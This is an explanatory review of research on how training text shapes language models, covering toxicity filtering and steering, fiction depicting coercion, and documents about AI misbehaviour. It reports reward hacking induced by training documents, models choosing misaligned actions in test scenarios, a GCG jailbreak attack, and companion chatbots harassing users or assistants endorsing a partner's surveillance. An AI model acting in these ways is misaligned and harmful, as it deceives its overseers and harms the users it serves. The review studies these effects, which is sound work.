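Filtering has a large effect on toxic output, and the effect grows steadily as the filter gets stricter. The same pattern appeared when Longpre and colleagues filtered the Pile, a corpus that combines web pages with books, academic papers and code. The losses in detection and question answering are much smaller. The researchers point out that part of the loss in question answering may come from training on less text. That can't be the whole explanation if the result for the inverse filter is right, since the model trained on inverse-filtered data also had less text and did better.

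The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the small differences may be noise. On one of the detection tests, the paper gives two different scores for the model trained on all of C4, 91.2 and 93.1. The inverse-filtered model scored 93.2 on that test, which is 2.0 points above the first score but only 0.1 above the second.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise detection during pretraining and deal with toxic output later, using other methods. This advice depends on whether those methods work as well on a model trained on more toxic text.

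### The 4chan experiment

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, directly tested whether more toxic pretraining text makes a model more toxic. They distinguish how toxic a base model is from how far developers can reduce that toxicity without harming the model's other abilities. A more toxic base model can be easier to correct in this way.

The researchers pretrained several versions of Olmo-1B, an earlier and much smaller relative of Olmo 3, on C4 and on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a barely moderated anonymous forum. They raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, while keeping the amount of C4 constant so that every version had the same amount of ordinary text to learn from. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

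Consistent with the earlier studies, the untreated models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 20%. Perspective scored the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and benign statements about 13 demographic groups, the clean model scored 41.40 and the model with 10% 4chan scored 49.50.

Li and colleagues then corrected the models in several ways, mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from earlier tokens. For each head, they used a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations. They chose the 30 heads whose activations best distinguished the two and shifted those activations away from the toxic side at a weak, medium or strong setting.

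Weak steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only from 41.40 to 36.30, but the 4chan model's from 49.50 to 16.25. The table gives the results for all treatments. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the model predicts such text less well.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
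|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
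| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The very low scores under strong steering are less impressive because the 4chan model's loss also rose, from 2.62 to 3.23 (a perplexity increase from about 14 to about 25). It makes more sense to compare the two models at a similar loss, as with the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

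So the advantage under heavier steering depends on the test. This may be because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen texts. If they used the same probes for steering, the method would fit ToxiGen prompts best. With weak steering, which barely affected the loss, the 4chan model did better on both tests.

The preference training result may matter more in practice, because the method used, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is a common form of post-training and hardly changes the loss. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the model with 10% 4chan. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller (37.62 versus 39.27), and with two seeds per version it could be chance.

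Adding more 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%, at 26.88, and rose to 29.34 at 20%. After supervised fine-tuning, it likewise rose from 37.45 to 38.20. The researchers say they chose 25% as a deliberately excessive upper limit, and that developers would have to find the best share by experiment.

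Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that uses a model's parameters to search for wording that makes it comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced the rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The difference between the models under strong steering is 15 of 200 requests, which is weak evidence that the 4chan text made the model more resistant.

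### Why a rare concept may be harder to suppress

The proposed explanation is about how a model represents concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of the model's activations, and steering pushes the activations along one of these directions. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition.

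Li and colleagues suggest that when a concept is rare in the training data, the model represents it with a direction close to those of more common concepts. If toxicity is rare, steering the model away from it also disturbs these other concepts and damages the model's general abilities. More toxic text would give toxicity a more separate direction.

They measure this overlap with a quantity called entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, as a vector of length one, then its entanglement is

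E_i = max over all j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|.

For vectors of length one, v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between them, so a concept's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's direction. It is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The definition uses the absolute value because moving along one direction also affects concepts whose directions point the opposite way.

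Suppose a model has only two dimensions to represent three concepts: toxicity, medicine and sport. If their directions are at 0°, 60° and 120°, each pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5, so every concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity is instead at 90°, medicine at 10° and sport at −10°, toxicity is 80° from medicine and 100° from sport, so its entanglement falls to 0.17. But medicine and sport are now only 20° apart, so their entanglement rises to 0.94.

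If a developer then shifts an activation two units away from toxicity, its position along the medicine direction changes by one unit in the first arrangement and by about 0.35 in the second. Steering does less damage in the second arrangement, but medicine and sport are harder to separate.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network with four dimensions. They generated its training data from three simple rules, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in its own way, and treated the resulting 12 sequences as the features to be represented. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). This minimum is 0.5 in the example above and about 0.43 for Li and colleagues' 12 features in four dimensions.

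The researchers made one rule rarer than the other two and trained the network ten times at each level of rarity. As the rare rule's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply toward the others' average of about 0.8. This supports the first half of the explanation, but in a very artificial setting. It doesn't explain the reversal above 10% in the larger models, which the researchers leave to future work.

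In Olmo-1B, they compared how accurately probes detected toxicity in the clean model and in the model with 25% 4chan data. They didn't measure entanglement because nobody knows how many features Olmo-1B has. Average probe accuracy across heads was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher in the 4chan model (95% confidence interval). The 4chan model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which are the heads that steering relies on.

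But a direction can separate toxic from harmless text well and still overlap with the direction for another concept. The probe results show that the 4chan model represents toxicity somewhat more clearly. They are compatible with lower entanglement but don't demonstrate it. The interval also describes differences between heads in two particular networks, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary after retraining the networks.

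Two studies of other concepts give the explanation some indirect support. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) examined factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. It found a strong correlation between how often the two terms appeared together in the pretraining data and how well a linear representation captured the relation. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that models become steerable for different concepts at different points in pretraining. Neither result concerns the effect of adding toxic text.

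### How far the result holds

Olmo-1B is a very small model by current standards, and Li and colleagues trained it on at most 25.7 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the maximum for Olmo 3. The versions they compared on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, scored between 31.2% and 32.8%, while guessing would score 25%. A larger model has more dimensions and is trained on far more text, including more toxic text in absolute terms. It might already represent toxicity well enough without extra 4chan posts, or it might benefit from a different share of them in its training data.

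The experiment also doesn't show whether the toxicity of the 4chan posts caused the improvement. The posts differ from C4 in being short, informal and conversational as well as toxic. The paper doesn't include a comparison with the same amount of text from a polite forum, which would have helped separate these explanations. Models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens in total. Li and colleagues repeated the MMLU comparison with equal numbers of tokens, but they report no such check for toxicity.

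"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" describes C4 as completely clean and 4chan as completely toxic, or nearly so, without measuring either. But Mendu and colleagues found toxic pages in C4, so even the "clean" model probably saw some harmful text. 4chan is also a narrow sample of harmful writing. Its insults and slurs are easy to recognise, unlike a story that presents coercion as romance. The experiment doesn't show that adding such stories would make a model easier to correct.

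Only Perspective scored the models' continuations, so a steered model could get a low toxicity score by expressing the same prejudice politely. Welbl and colleagues' human ratings suggest that Perspective also makes the opposite error, giving high scores to harmless continuations. Comparing models within one study doesn't correct such errors if they affect one model more than another.

Welbl and colleagues' 2021 results also point in the other direction. They steered both their standard model and their most strictly filtered one with PPLM, an older method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust a model's activations as it writes. Steering cut the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation by roughly half, from 44% to 25% for the standard model and from 17% to 9% for the filtered one, and the filtered model remained less toxic.

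This shows that removing toxic text doesn't necessarily make a model harder to steer. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the experiment used a different steering method and compared ordinary web text with heavily filtered web text, with no added 4chan posts. There seems to be no direct replication of the 4chan experiment as of October 2026.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method for reducing toxicity that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with ordinary training and up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. These results don't show whether a model trained this way would be easier or harder to correct afterwards.

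*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe output. Even models trained only on images that the filter had not marked as unsafe produced some unsafe output. Further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every version, so later training can undo part of the benefit of filtering. By contrast, when Tice and colleagues further fine-tuned their language models on harmless multiple-choice questions and code, the differences in misalignment rate from pretraining largely remained.

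## Do depictions of coercion change what a model treats as acceptable?

Toxicity scores do little to answer this question, because a story that romanticises coercion and a reply that excuses it may both contain no abusive language. Coercion is therefore a good test of whether models learn attitudes, as well as offensive language, from stories. It includes non-consensual sex and coercive control, in which one partner limits the other's freedom through a lasting pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules.

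Existing evidence covers the stories in training corpora and what finished assistants say when users describe coercion. But no published experiment appears to have changed only the depictions of coercion in the training text and then tested the model's judgements. So nobody has yet shown whether such stories make a model more accepting of coercion.

### Romance novels and fan fiction

BookCorpus is a collection of free, self-published books from the ebook site Smashwords. Developers used it to train the first GPT model and BERT, an early language model from Google. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) found that its 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of all the books they found on Smashwords in 2021.

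Training text can contain a lot of romance without containing much coercion. Bandy and Vincent discuss one novel about a police officer and a woman from a coffee shop. It opens with a notice that it is for adults and may include explicit sex, drug use and violence, and Smashwords lists it with the tags "alpha male" and "submissive female". They expect that a model trained on many similar books could reproduce harmful gender stereotypes, but they didn't train one to check. The tags describe a relationship of dominance, which may be fully consensual.

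Fan fiction, which amateur writers base on existing books, films and series, has more specific labels. *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022) describes the system on Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site. Its four standard warnings cover graphic violence, the death of a major character, sexual activity involving minors, and "Rape/Non-Con", which means sex without consent. Writers choose the warnings themselves and may decline to use any, so the number of works with a warning can differ from the number with that content. Of the 7.9 million works the researchers collected, 571,525 had the violence warning.

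The amount of this fiction in commercial models' training data is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture* claims that Common Crawl contains most of the 32 billion words that the site held in 2019. Its evidence is that the stories were public and that a GPT-based writing tool could imitate a genre peculiar to fan fiction. This is good evidence that the tool's models were trained on some fan fiction, but it doesn't establish how much.

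### When the warning and the story are separated

The warning a reader sees before starting a story may be missing from the text a model is trained on. This is partly documented for BookCorpus. The retailer's tags were on the shop page, and the text files contain only the book. According to Bandy and Vincent, some files also seem to have lost the text before and after the story, where an adult notice would be, while others still have it. The creators of BookCorpus don't explain how they cleaned the files. They also distributed a version with one sentence per line in two enormous files, where nothing marks which book a surviving notice belongs to.

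Archive of Our Own lists warnings with the other information about a work, and they apply to the whole work. They reach a model only if the collection software keeps that part of the page, and no study seems to have measured how often it does. Even when a warning is kept, it may be too far from the relevant scene to help. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, while the works in Wolska and colleagues' datasets had average lengths of about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens. Newer models read much longer passages, so distance is less of a problem for them.

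The warning also doesn't distinguish depiction from endorsement. A story about a survivor who leaves her abuser and one in which the abuse turns into love could both have the "Rape/Non-Con" label.

### What novels changed in BERT

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment on fiction. Roland and So trained two BERT models on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, so they could test what the second model had learned from the novels by hiding words in new passages.

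In Wikipedia articles, the BERT model trained without novels correctly guessed 65% of the hidden words, and the model trained with novels guessed 63%. In novels that neither model had seen, the model trained without novels guessed 54% and the model trained with them guessed 66%. Training on novels also improved predictions of some words in the Wikipedia articles, including "you", "her", "know", "want" and "could". Roland and So conclude that fiction taught BERT to keep track of people and of what they think and want.

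To find out which passages the novels helped with most, they compared the two models' losses. If L_W is the average loss per hidden word for the Wikipedia model and L_F is the loss for the model that also saw novels, the gain in bits per word is

(L_W − L_F) / ln 2.

Across all the test passages from novels, the gain was about 1.03 bits, so the second model typically gave the correct word about twice as much probability. The researchers then read the passage with the highest gain from each of up to 50 authors. Nearly all included at least one man and one woman, usually at a turning point in the story. Roland and So concluded that gender matters in these passages because of how men and women "exert force or power over each other".

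In the passage the researchers analyse most closely, a man sits by a woman's hospital bed after a car accident. When she sends him home to rest, he clenches his jaw because he wants to argue, but he gives in and promises to return with dinner. The researchers read this as his earlier aggression turning into protectiveness. The scene itself contains no coercion, though critics of the genre do worry about romances that treat aggression as an early form of love.

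Comparing the two models is a controlled test of adding fiction. The conclusion about gender is much weaker, because it comes from the researchers' own reading of about 50 passages by human novelists. Many randomly chosen romance passages would probably also contain a man and a woman in conflict. The analysis identifies the kind of text that novels help BERT predict. It doesn't test whether BERT treats the use of power as acceptable, and the experiment didn't compare novels that approve of coercion with novels that condemn it.

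### How finished assistants respond to a controlling partner

Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, tested seven assistants in June 2026. In the scenario, a woman's boyfriend wants to track her phone's location and is upset that she first said no. She has decided that he is right and asks the assistant to help her write a letter apologising, accepting all the blame and promising to do as he says. The researchers translated the request into nine languages, varied the boyfriend's stated reason and his level of distress, and collected 3,528 replies.

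In every language, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter. For the other five models (Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick), the table gives the percentage of replies that declined outright and the percentage that described the tracking as control under each of the boyfriend's reasons.

| Language | Declined | Named control: affection | Named control: jealousy | Named control: protecting her | Named control: an ex betrayed him |
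|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 60 |
| English | 70 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 54 |
| Catalan | 61 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 79 |
| Russian | 55 | 86 | 83 | 86 | 86 |
| French | 52 | 66 | 81 | 74 | 71 |
| Arabic | 50 | 60 | 59 | 73 | 50 |
| Spanish | 47 | 69 | 79 | 84 | 67 |
| Hindi | 36 | 53 | 57 | 83 | 40 |
| Chinese | 20 | 60 | 56 | 70 | 63 |

A model can recognise control and still help with it. In Chinese, the five models pointed out the control about as often as in English but refused to help far less often. In Hindi, they pointed it out in 83% of replies when the boyfriend said he wanted to protect her, but in only 40% when he said a former partner had cheated on him. The models pointed out the control more often when he was more distressed, in 73% of replies compared with 65% when he was less distressed.

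Some replies also adopted the woman's view of events, either by agreeing that she was to blame or by describing the surveillance as devotion. This happened in 49% of the Hindi and Chinese replies from the five models, compared with 10% of the English ones. These figures are less certain than the others because no human coders checked this measure separately.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the training text may explain part of the pattern. For example, the models did better in Catalan than in Spanish, and Catalan has a strong tradition of feminist writing about consent and control. But the researchers didn't measure any corpus, and they describe this explanation as conjecture. Differences in safety training could also explain the results. DeepSeek declined 84% of the requests in English and 2% in Chinese, and Qwen declined 96% in English and 25% in Chinese, perhaps because their Chinese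 developers did less safety training in Chinese than in English.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 presumably also learned from web text full of romances and victim-blaming forum posts. If so, a model trained on such text can still reply well, at least to this one scripted request. It is still unknown whether such text makes good behaviour harder to achieve or less reliable in unusual situations.

### Who gets the blame

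In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply the same standard regardless of gender. They took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and made four versions of each, covering every combination of male and female victim and perpetrator. They then asked four models whether each version described partner violence.

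The models' results differed widely for the same posts. Grok 3 flagged partner violence in 16% to 20% of them, depending on the partners' genders, and Llama 4 in 31% to 40%. All four models flagged it more often when a man mistreated a woman than when a woman mistreated a man. The gap was largest for the GPT model (16.2% versus 12.2%) and less than one percentage point for Gemini and Llama.

The posts had no expert labels, so the study can show that the answers were inconsistent but not which ones were right. Some of the data also looks doubtful. Gemini's reported results for two women and for two men are identical to two decimal places on all ten questions, which is unlikely unless there was a mistake. The paper also gives the GPT model two different names.

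A larger study, *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tendency using 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing the gender of the writer or the other person altered only a minority of the verdicts from four models, but the changes consistently favoured women. The odds that a model blamed the writer were 9% to 52% lower when the writer was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman.

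In these two studies, models were less lenient when a man mistreated a woman than when a woman mistreated a man. One might expect the opposite if they had simply copied the standards of romances that excuse dominant men. But the studies compare a model's treatment of men and women, so they don't show whether its overall standard is too lenient. Prama and colleagues attribute the bias to online training data, but they examined only the models' answers, and post-training could also have caused it.

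Studies of sexual offences have found mixed results. *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026) examined whether models repeat rape myths, such as the belief that victims bring an assault on themselves, in cases where someone shared intimate images without consent. Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises what appears to be the same study. According to the summary, all four models put most of the blame on the perpetrator in the ten test cases, but several still showed some bias.

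In *The biased co-counsel*, researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to act as the defence lawyer in a sexual assault case under Greek law. In 90 runs, the model often bypassed the current law, which is based on consent. This is weak evidence about what the model would accept when giving its own assessment, because a defence lawyer's job is to argue for the accused.

### Coercive conduct by companion chatbots

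Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or romantic partners, can behave coercively towards users. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed user reviews of one such chatbot, Replika. Some reviewers wrote that it kept making sexual advances after they told it to stop, or ignored their choice of a non-romantic relationship. In 79 reviews (9.9%), users complained that it started sexual conversations unusually early.

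*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classified harmful behaviour by Replika and put 3,539 cases, or 34.3%, under harassment and violence. This category includes unwanted sexual remarks but is broader than sexual coercion. The taxonomy also has a category for control, in which the chatbot gives orders or asserts dominance over the user. People are more likely to report a conversation that upset them, so the 34.3% is not an estimate of how many users experience harassment or violence.

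The chatbot Replika's behaviour may have little to do with romance novels in its pretraining data, because at least some of it seems to have come from commercial design. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* describes how the chatbot pressed users to buy virtual outfits or pay for a more advanced relationship. The company also allowed it to send suggestive pictures.

An instruction to play a partner can also change a model's answers without any further training. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, told five Llama models to be the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner and compared them with the same models without a role. One of their tests asked the model to pair words such as "powerful" and "submissive" with a man's or a woman's name. The bias score is

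bias = (share of words paired with the woman's name that are submissive) + (share of words paired with the man's name that are powerful) − 1.

The score is 0 when there is no bias and 0.5 when both shares are three-quarters. The larger models generally scored higher. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, playing a partner generally increased bias on questions about abuse, especially psychological abuse, but female roles reduced it on questions about submissiveness. The models often refused to answer, and did so more often when playing a role, which makes the scores harder to compare. The changes came from the prompt alone, so a companion's behaviour doesn't on its own show what its training text contained.

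### Training on stated values

An older experiment did change training text about abuse and consent, but the text stated values instead of telling stories. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions with carefully written answers. They first wrote down the positions the answers should respect, including opposition to violence, non-consensual acts in relationships and non-consensual sex. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on 100 extracts of similar length from books and Wikipedia.

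Human raters scored how well each text matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. In every category, the models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher, and the improvement was greatest in the largest models. Most of the 80 questions were about general topics such as science and history, and only ten targeted the sensitive categories. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the fine-tuning drew on similar text that GPT-3 had already seen in pretraining.

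This shows that a small amount of text late in training can change what a model says about such subjects. But there were only five test questions per category, and all of them asked for an opinion or advice. The experiment doesn't show whether a story that merely depicts coercion has a similar effect, or whether 80 good answers would outweigh thousands of stories that romanticise it.

### Does fiction normalise coercion or help a model recognise it?

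Depictions of coercion may normalise it because language models are trained to predict text. If a character's refusal often leads to pursuit and then to a happy marriage, a model that predicts such plots well has learned to expect that sequence. Bandy and Vincent add that adult content does little harm when adults knowingly read it, but that people reading a language model's output often don't know they are being exposed to it. On this view, fiction does most damage when the narrator approves of the coercion and the content warning has been lost.

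The opposing argument is that a model needs to have seen coercion to recognise it. Controlling partners say they are worried, or that somebody hurt them before, and rarely call their behaviour control. Chang and colleagues found that such excuses could affect whether models called it control. Novels contain many scenes in which one character works out another's intentions from their words and actions, and the BERT experiment suggests that models learn from such scenes. In filtering experiments, removing toxic text also made models somewhat worse at detecting toxicity, though nobody seems to have repeated these experiments for coercion.

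Wolska and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise violent fan fiction, using the authors' own warnings as labels. The best F1 score was 0.80 when 40% of the test works had the warning, and 0.69 on a harder version of the task where only 20% did. Every training story had a label, so the result doesn't show that a language model would learn to recognise violence from unlabelled fiction.

Both sides could be right, because one is mainly about what a model tends to do and the other about what it knows. The same novels could teach a model to identify a controlling partner and also to expect the victim to forgive him. A test would therefore need to measure the two separately. *Shifting the Blame*, a study of how people judge stories of sexual assault, does this by using separate questions for whether the outcome was an assault and how far the victim could have prevented it.

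Researchers could train models on three versions of the same stories and ask each model the same questions. In one version the narrator would approve of the coercion, in another the story would show the harm it does, and the third would contain no coercion. The amount of text, the style and the later training would have to be the same for each model. If the first model blamed victims more than the second but recognised assaults equally well, the cause would be how the stories portrayed coercion, not simply its presence.

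## Do accounts of bad conduct change how an assistant behaves?

In controlled experiments, adding accounts of bad conduct to a model's training text, with the rest of the training unchanged, made the model do worse on tests of how it behaves as an assistant. Adding accounts of good conduct improved the results, often by a wider margin. Most of these experiments used accounts of AI systems, though one set used stories about people. It is less clear how much of the effect remains after the post-training of a commercial assistant, or how well the tests predict behaviour in real use.

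### How a description becomes conduct

In pretraining, a model learns how characters of many kinds behave, and the prompt and later training affect which one it writes as. Training text about AI systems or helpful people could therefore affect what the model predicts an assistant will do, and how it behaves when it writes as one.

As a simplification, suppose that a prompt leaves the model uncertain about which kind of character c it should write. The probability of an action a is then

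P(a | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) · P(a | c).

Suppose the model gives a 95% weight to the assistant being a conscientious professional, who would sabotage 1% of tasks, and 5% to it being a rogue computer from a film, which would sabotage 60%. The overall probability of sabotage is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4%, and about three-quarters of it comes from the rogue computer. Accounts of AI systems that turn on their developers could raise this probability by giving the rogue computer more weight. Stories in which conscientious professionals quietly betray their clients could raise it by increasing the professional's rate of sabotage.

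Out-of-context learning, which researchers usually call "out-of-context reasoning", happens when a model applies information from its training documents that the prompt doesn't state. Suppose that some training documents report that a chatbot called Orla always answers in rhyme, but none of them quotes an answer. If a user later tells the model only that it is Orla, and it replies in rhyme, it is acting on the description in those documents.

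### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a programmer rewrites the tests so that broken code passes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking could lead it to do the same. They generated two sets of documents, one in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length and use its vocabulary about equally often, but neither contains a demonstration. Any difference between models trained on them should therefore come from what the documents claim about Claude, not from the topic.

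The researchers continued pretraining several models on either documents in which Claude reward hacks or documents in which it doesn't, then gave them mildly tempting tasks. One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. For a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. But one model got no worse after the first set, and the smallest got no better after the second.

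More serious behaviour stayed rare. When the code that graded its programming answers had a flaw, the Haiku model trained on text about hacking tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in this behaviour and in deception. Smaller effects sometimes remained, such as a greater tendency to agree with a user's politics. Hu and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and expected that using both would remove more of the effects.

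They call the work preliminary, and it used a lot of text on one subject, 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other. But it shows that descriptions alone can move a model's behaviour in either direction.

### AI misbehaviour in pretraining

Tice and colleagues asked the same question about pretraining, using the 6.9-billion-parameter models and two-choice scenarios introduced earlier. After pretraining, each model had 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on unfiltered data, one without material about AI, and others with added documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the action its developers would not want in the misaligned documents and the acceptable action in the aligned ones, which explain the choice and often show the AI considering the other action first.

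These documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science-fiction scenes and film summaries. They made up about 1% of the training tokens. The researchers wrote them to match 2,671 of the test questions, averaging about 2,800 of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

Some models were trained on the added documents throughout pretraining and midtraining. Others were trained on them only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training after it. The late versions used about 500 million tokens of added text, compared with 5.5 billion in the full version. The table gives the misalignment rate in percent. For the last two columns, the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. The prompts for base models were different, so comparisons within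 a column are safer.

| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Material about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
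| Misaligned examples at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned examples at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Material about AI removed, aligned examples throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Among the base models, adding aligned examples lowered the rate much more than removing material about AI did. Doing both helped a little more, but after post-training the extra benefit was only one or two percentage points. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples matters more than removing bad ones, and they doubt that the extra gain justifies filtering a whole corpus.

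Misaligned examples had a clear effect on the base models only when they came at the end of training. When they were spread throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 45% to 51% on matched questions and stayed at 40% on held-out questions. When they came at the end, with a tenth as many tokens, the rate rose to 74% on matched questions and 68% on held-out questions.

The filter removed far more than accounts of bad conduct, so the fall from 45% to 31% measures the effect of removing writing about AI in general, including much neutral technical text. The filter deleted any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The terms that triggered it most often included "machine learning" and "neural networks". One deleted page was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a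 course on networking.

The filtered model may also have had only a vague idea of what an AI system is. On a personality questionnaire, its base version scored higher than the unfiltered one for traits such as psychopathy. The researchers attribute the higher scores to its answers being closer to random guessing.

### Guessing, single runs and matched documents

A two-choice question doesn't require a model to form a plan, use a tool or keep up a deception, and models this small couldn't do these things well. The better answer is also fairly obvious. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned option in less than 1% of cases when told to be helpful and harmless, and in 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A low rate of misaligned answers may therefore mean a model has learned which answer people expect from a good assistant.

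Guessing also complicates the comparison. A model that always picks the first option scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position of the models in the study, though the bias was reportedly modest. Some of its 45% may reflect this bias, so the improvement to 9% may partly be a change from indifference to a clear preference for the good option. The 51% for misaligned examples throughout training is no different from guessing. The rates of 60% to 74% after late misaligned examples can't come from guessing, so they are the best evidence that accounts of bad conduct can make a model prefer the bad option.

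Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Their standard errors measure variation between eight wordings of the questions, and a second run on the same data might give a different rate. This does little to weaken the main result, because all six base models trained with aligned examples, three on filtered and three on unfiltered text, scored below 10% on both sets of questions. The late versions on unfiltered text also started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered baseline, so differences between pretraining runs can't explain their scores. The filtering result has less support because it comes from comparing one filtered base model with one unfiltered one.

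A more serious objection is that the researchers wrote the documents to fit the test, so a model could have memorised which choice goes with which scenario. The held-out questions mostly rule that out, because the rate on them also fell, from 40% to 6%. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar dangers, so the held-out set only tests whether the lesson carries over to new questions of the same kind. That is easier than applying it to a different kind of situation.

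Two other results suggest that the models learned a fairly narrow lesson. They scored almost the same on a standard questionnaire about five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness. Aligned examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, including the one whose pretraining included aligned examples throughout.

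### What remains after post-training

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. With the prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34% of the matched scenarios, and the model with aligned examples throughout chose it in 9%. Without any such prompt, the rates were 35% and 13%.

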